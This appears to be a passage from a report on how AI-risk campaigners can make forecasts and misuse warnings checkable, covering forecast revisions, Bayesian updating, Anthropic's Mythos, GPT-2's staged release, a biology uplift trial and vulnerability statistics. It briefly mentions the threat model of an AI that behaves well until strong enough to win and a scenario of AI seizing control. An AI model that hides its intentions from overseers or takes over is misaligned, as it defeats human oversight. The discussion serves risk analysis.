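Weather warnings are an imperfect comparison because residents of a flood-prone town hear many of them and gradually learn how often the forecasters are right, whereas a warning of extinction comes with no such record. Listeners can judge an AI campaigner's reliability only by the campaigner's other predictions, such as how fast AI would improve or whether smaller disasters would happen first.

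### Forecasts that change

Changing a forecast can reduce trust even if the new one is better. According to Stedtnitz and colleagues, an experiment by Kreps and Kriner (2020) found that people reacted badly to learning that COVID-19 death tolls were worse than scientists had estimated. AI forecasts have also changed a lot. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, only 14 months apart, the date by which researchers expected AI to match human performance moved one to five decades earlier, depending on how the question defined human performance.

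The revisions have mostly been towards faster progress. Todd (2026), who writes about AI and made public forecasts of his own, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who forecast at a professional standard, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

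AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by AI to the Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

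Forecasters have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the forecast. Todd's forecasts became more accurate once he stopped assuming that the recent speed-up would fade.

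Todd's review weakens the objection that AI warnings rest on hype about how fast the technology is moving. It doesn't show that the warnings are right, because he scored forecasts of abilities and revenue, and he was correct to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI, wrote an essay predicting what the world would look like in 2026. Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the essay's technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics and culture didn't. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what governments and companies do, so a good record on technical questions is only a limited reason to trust someone's estimate of the odds of extinction.

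Dates also cause misunderstanding. Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, described superhuman AI systems that could seize control from humanity. Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. He adds that it described the course of events the forecasters thought most likely, which came earlier than the date by which they thought the chances were even.

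Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance the event won't happen then, and the total chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030. If 2027 passes without the event, someone who remembers only that date will probably think the forecaster was wrong. A speaker can avoid this by giving two dates, for instance "there's a one in five chance by the end of 2027 and an even chance by 2030".

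### Saying in advance what would change the estimate

Speakers who revise their odds look less evasive if they have already said what would make them do it. Suppose a speaker thinks we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where the chance of a visible AI disaster is 30% each year, or a safer one, where it is 10%. "Disaster" here means something far short of extinction, such as an AI system killing hundreds of people.

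The chance of a year without a disaster is 0.7 in the dangerous world and 0.9 in the safer one. After *n* quiet years, the chance that we are in the dangerous world is

0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ)

For three years that is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.729), or about 32%. Suppose the speaker also puts the chance of extinction at 20% in the dangerous world and near zero in the safer one. The estimate then changes as follows.

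| What happens | Chance that the world is the dangerous one | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 10% |
| One quiet year | 44% | 9% |
| Three quiet years | 32% | 6% |
| A disaster in the first year | 75% | 15% |
| Three quiet years, then a disaster | 59% | 12% |

The speaker can now say: "I'd put the chance of extinction at about 10%. If there's no serious AI disaster in the next three years, I'll come down to about 6%. If there's one next year, I'll go up to 15%." Three quiet years would then be a reason to worry less, but they wouldn't prove that the warning was foolish, because they would happen about a third of the time even in the dangerous world.

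By the same arithmetic, a speaker can't count only the bad news. In this example, a disaster in the first year has a 20% chance overall and would raise the speaker's estimate from 50% to 75%, while a year without one would lower it to 43.75%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 43.75% = 50%, which is where the speaker started. So anyone who says that the Hugging Face incident made them more worried has to accept that a long run without such incidents should make them less worried.

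How much a few quiet years should lower the speaker's estimate depends on how different the two worlds are. If the yearly chance of disaster were 12% in the dangerous world and 10% in the safer one, three quiet years would lower the speaker's probability of being in the dangerous world only from 50% to 48%. Some people argue that a truly dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. They would expect the same number of visible disasters in both worlds, so quiet years would not change their estimate. Their position is consistent, but it means they can't cite disasters as evidence either. They should name something else that would change their minds, such as a reliable method for checking what an AI system is trying to do.

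Precautions also make a forecast harder to check. If governments force companies to test their AI systems, a year without incidents may mean that the tests worked, so the speaker should say beforehand how much credit they would give such a law.

Some forecasters already do parts of this. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt whose title states what would change his forecast. He wrote that he would "radically shorten" his timelines (his forecast of when very advanced AI will arrive) if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's staff four times as productive. Kokotajlo publicly reviewed his 2021 essay for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

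The promise is useful only if other people can check whether the speaker has kept it. "A serious AI disaster" is too vague, because a campaigner could count any embarrassing chatbot mistake and a sceptic could dismiss a hacked hospital. The speaker should first set a threshold, such as at least 100 deaths that an independent investigation attributes to an AI system acting against its operators' instructions. They should then publish it with a date on which they will report back, whatever has happened by then.

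## How can people be warned of AI misuse when the evidence cannot be published?

A warning about misuse is harder to check than a forecast with a published threshold and date, because the details that would prove the danger might also help somebody cause it. A company whose model gave useful advice on a biological weapon can't publish the conversation, so it can only publish a summary and ask people to trust it. Speakers can make such warnings easier to check by withholding only what would help an attacker and letting outsiders inspect the rest, though there is little direct evidence of how much trust this builds.

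### Asking people to trust a summary

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws the software's developers didn't know about, "in every major operating system and every major web browser". It gave technical details for only some of them because, it said, over 99% had not yet been repaired and publishing the details would be irresponsible.

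Evidence can be withheld for good reason, since publishing it may help attackers. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in software made by the company BeyondTrust. One group of hackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days.

But a company with weak evidence could give the same reason. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that the model's 244-page system card, the safety report published alongside it, uses the word "thousands" once, and not about software flaws. Its cybersecurity section contained no list of flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. Anthropic could have published the false-positive rate without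 helping attackers, unlike a list of unrepaired flaws. By leaving out both, it made its legitimate secrecy harder to tell apart from a lack of evidence.

Listeners who can't examine the evidence will examine the speaker's motives instead, and calling a model "too dangerous to release" makes it sound like a very powerful product. They may also wonder how the speaker chose which details to make public. The announcement of Mythos Preview featured a 27-year-old flaw that the model had found in OpenBSD, one of the operating systems it searched. That striking example doesn't show how good the typical finding was.

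In May 2026 Google warned that someone had tried to attack a piece of software with code that Google judged to be AI-built. It didn't name the software but did explain its judgement, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). The code contained excessive explanatory comments, a made-up severity rating and patterns common in AI-generated programs. A sceptic can assess these clues and notice, for instance, that they suggest AI wrote the code but are weaker evidence that AI, and not a person, found the flaw. Google could publish this reasoning because it was no use to an attacker.

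### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

AI companies first had this argument over GPT-2, an OpenAI model that learned to write by predicting the next word in 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model in February and said the company would withhold the full version, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, such as fake news articles, impersonations and spam. It released a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full model's size.

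OpenAI did show some evidence. It published samples of the model's writing, admitted it had chosen them by hand, and said only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable, even on familiar topics. It also said that it wasn't sure the decision was right, that other researchers could probably reproduce the model, and that it would discuss the policy again in six months.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model "raised eyebrows", according to the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing scientists who wanted to reproduce it. Without the full model, outsiders couldn't measure how well it worked or how dangerous it was.

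OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, while giving selected partners in AI and security early access to the biggest ones. Some others copied its caution. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, although it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It judged the staged release worth repeating.

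Sceptics still cite OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm. The warning does look excessive for that particular model. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, and GPT-2 is feeble by today's standards. But a lack of misuse would also be expected if the model was dangerous and few people could get hold of it. The warning was right about language models in general, since people now use them for spam, impersonation and fake articles.

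The announcement was weak because nobody could say what would have proved it wrong. When OpenAI released a larger version in May, it listed factors it had considered, such as how easily people could use the model and what misuse it had seen, but it didn't say which findings would have made it stop. So critics could call the full release an admission that the danger had been imaginary, while OpenAI could call it the successful end of an experiment.

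Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, which made a similar decision about Mythos Preview seven years after the announcement.

### A trial that found no significant help, and a company that took precautions

In cybersecurity, secrecy is usually temporary because a company can fix a flaw and then publish it. Nobody can fix the human body in the same way, so a dangerous method in biology may stay dangerous permanently. Someone warning about AI and biological weapons may therefore never be able to show all the evidence.

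Researchers can still publish how much AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Both groups worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus.

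The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and expert forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had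 planned. They also warned against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, since models and users would both improve.

Models did improve. Anthropic uses two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

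The trial and Anthropic's decision are compatible. The trial measured what novices achieved with models from mid-2025, while Anthropic was deciding how to handle a model released more than a year later. A company may also reasonably take precautions before anyone has shown they are needed, because the first proof could be an attack.

A speaker could still mislead an audience with either one. "Scientists found that AI doesn't help people make biological weapons" leaves out the date and the small number of people who finished. "Anthropic admits that its AI can make biological weapons" presents a precaution as a proven ability, and confuses helping with doing the whole job. Campaigners may be tempted to use the frightening version with Trump voters and older people, who responded best to messages about weapons of mass destruction, and to leave out the trial.

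A truthful speaker would give everyone both facts, with their dates: "In a 2025 trial, beginners with AI did about as well as beginners with only the internet, though too few finished to rule out a real benefit. Today's models are much stronger. Anthropic now treats one of its models as if it could help someone make a known type of weapon. That's the company's judgement, and I don't know of a similar trial with the newer models." This is less exciting than either fact alone, but listeners who look up the trial or the system card won't find that the speaker left out an inconvenient fact.

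### One set of figures, two misleading stories

Figures on software flaws are public, so a speaker has no excuse for withholding them, but they are easy to misuse. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November, while a different counter found 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

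A speaker who used these figures to claim that AI has doubled the number of holes in the world's software would be misreading them, because a flaw exists before anyone records it. Dontje (2026) explains in *There's only so much code* that most of the new records concern old code in widely used products. Developers can now repair those flaws, so some of the increase is good news.

Another speaker could claim that nothing has changed, because attackers still use only 1.4% of flaws. That ignores the growing total:

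1.4% of 50,000 = 700

1.4% of 100,000 = 1,400

The real increase was smaller than this, because the share had been higher a year earlier, at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*). But the number of flaws with first evidence of exploitation did rise, from 884 in 2025 to 1,363 by mid-November 2026 (VulnCheck, 2026). Attackers also moved faster, with the median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation falling from 120 days to 80.

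Other organisations, including Google and the security firm Rapid7, have counted exploited flaws, and their results differ a great deal. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figures.

| Counter | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 in all of 2025 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| Google | 10.5 a month in 2025 | 18 a month, January to August |
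| Cisco Talos, as Dontje reports | Not given | Up 37% in a year |
| Rapid7 | About 40 in the second quarter of 2025 | About 40 in the second quarter of 2026 |

The organisations use different catalogues and periods, so their figures can all be right. A speaker can quote Google to frighten people or Rapid7 to calm them. Press reports can also mislead even careful readers. The line under Woollacott's headline put the growth at almost 100%, but a rise from 10.5 to 18 is 71%.

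The widely cited figure that 1.4% of recorded flaws are exploited is less reliable than it looks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately omits this ratio. More organisations can now issue official identifying numbers for flaws, so the recorded total rises partly for administrative reasons, and the exploited share falls even if attackers' behaviour does not change. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn.

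A speaker could accurately warn, "AI is helping people find software flaws about twice as fast as last year. Attackers still use very few of them, but by most counts they're using more than before, and sooner." That is a good reason to install updates promptly. It is not evidence that AI could help someone cause mass deaths, so a speaker who also makes that claim needs separate evidence for it.

### Letting outsiders see what the public can't

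Speakers who can't publish all their evidence can gain credibility by showing it to people who don't work for them. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the partners who received Mythos Preview could test the model themselves, but no public count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Such partners can reassure each other, but they can't do much to reassure the public unless they are free to publish their disagreements.

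Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's work on open-source software because the company kept a public ledger of its findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger held 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic had made 19.4% public and marked 217 as fixed. It had also marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Volunteers who run curl, a popular tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

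Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's criticisms with Anthropic's own figures and concluded that only some of the criticisms held up. A low number of repairs, for example, may be due more to overworked developers than to false findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) had already reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 "candidate" flaws. The claim of thousands of flaws now looks sounder than the harshest critics suggested but less impressive than the announcement made it seem, a view people could reach because they had numbers to debate.

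The ledger also lets Anthropic commit itself to findings that it can't yet reveal. For each one, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can realistically work out the description from the hash, and changing a single letter of the description would produce a completely different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that the description existed when the hash appeared, but not that the finding is correct or serious. The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash went online, so a cautious reader would rely on the later date. The method suits software better than biology, where the description may never be safe to publish.

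In biology, a speaker relies more on evaluators. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which weighed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders were also represented on the board, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The researchers disclosed this, but a sceptic could still object.

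Evidence on whether evaluators increase public trust is indirect. European shoppers judged sources partly by whether the sources shared their views on GM food, so people who think the danger of AI misuse is exaggerated may distrust any evaluator who confirms it. A company could address this by giving someone who has publicly doubted its warnings access to the evidence, and agreeing beforehand that this person may publish a verdict without the dangerous details.

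### Publishing the tests that found nothing

A group that publishes only alarming results gives people little reason to be alarmed. Suppose researchers run ten tests of a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

If there is no danger and the group publishes only the alarms, the public will still hear of a danger about two times in three. Publishing all ten results would let people see that chance alone would produce one alarm in ten.

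Null results, or findings of no effect, are also usually safer to release because they describe something that didn't work. Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial, so an unwelcome result would have been hard to hide. Their result counts against claims made in 2025 that chatbots were already turning beginners into virologists, but it also makes their method more believable if a later trial finds a large effect.

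Publishing a null result may also earn trust, as disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks did for health authorities in experiments. But those experiments did not test warnings about AI, and people might conclude from one null result that the whole danger is imaginary.

### Setting the threshold first

A company can also say in advance what test result would lead it to issue a warning. If it defines the threshold only after testing a model, it can choose one that suits its plans. Anthropic set its thresholds for biological weapons before it tested its newest models. Its judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one makes its decision about the lower one more credible, because a company that only wanted to advertise how powerful its models were could have claimed that they had crossed both.

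But Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs the tests and announces the result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company's judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A threshold such as "could significantly help" also leaves a lot open to interpretation. Hong and colleagues' trial was more precise, with a measurable pass mark for each task and assessors who didn't know which participants had used AI.

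Even the researchers who ran the trial had to change a threshold. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because the original was unrealistic under the conditions they had set. They did so before learning who had been in which group, and they reported the change. A company that moves a threshold could likewise publish the old version, the new one and the reason for the change before it announces which models have crossed it.

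People may give speakers only modest credit for publishing a threshold. In the experiment on GM soybeans, open research practices raised an organisation's credibility only slightly. Still, a published threshold lets critics catch a company that breaks its word, even if most people never read it.
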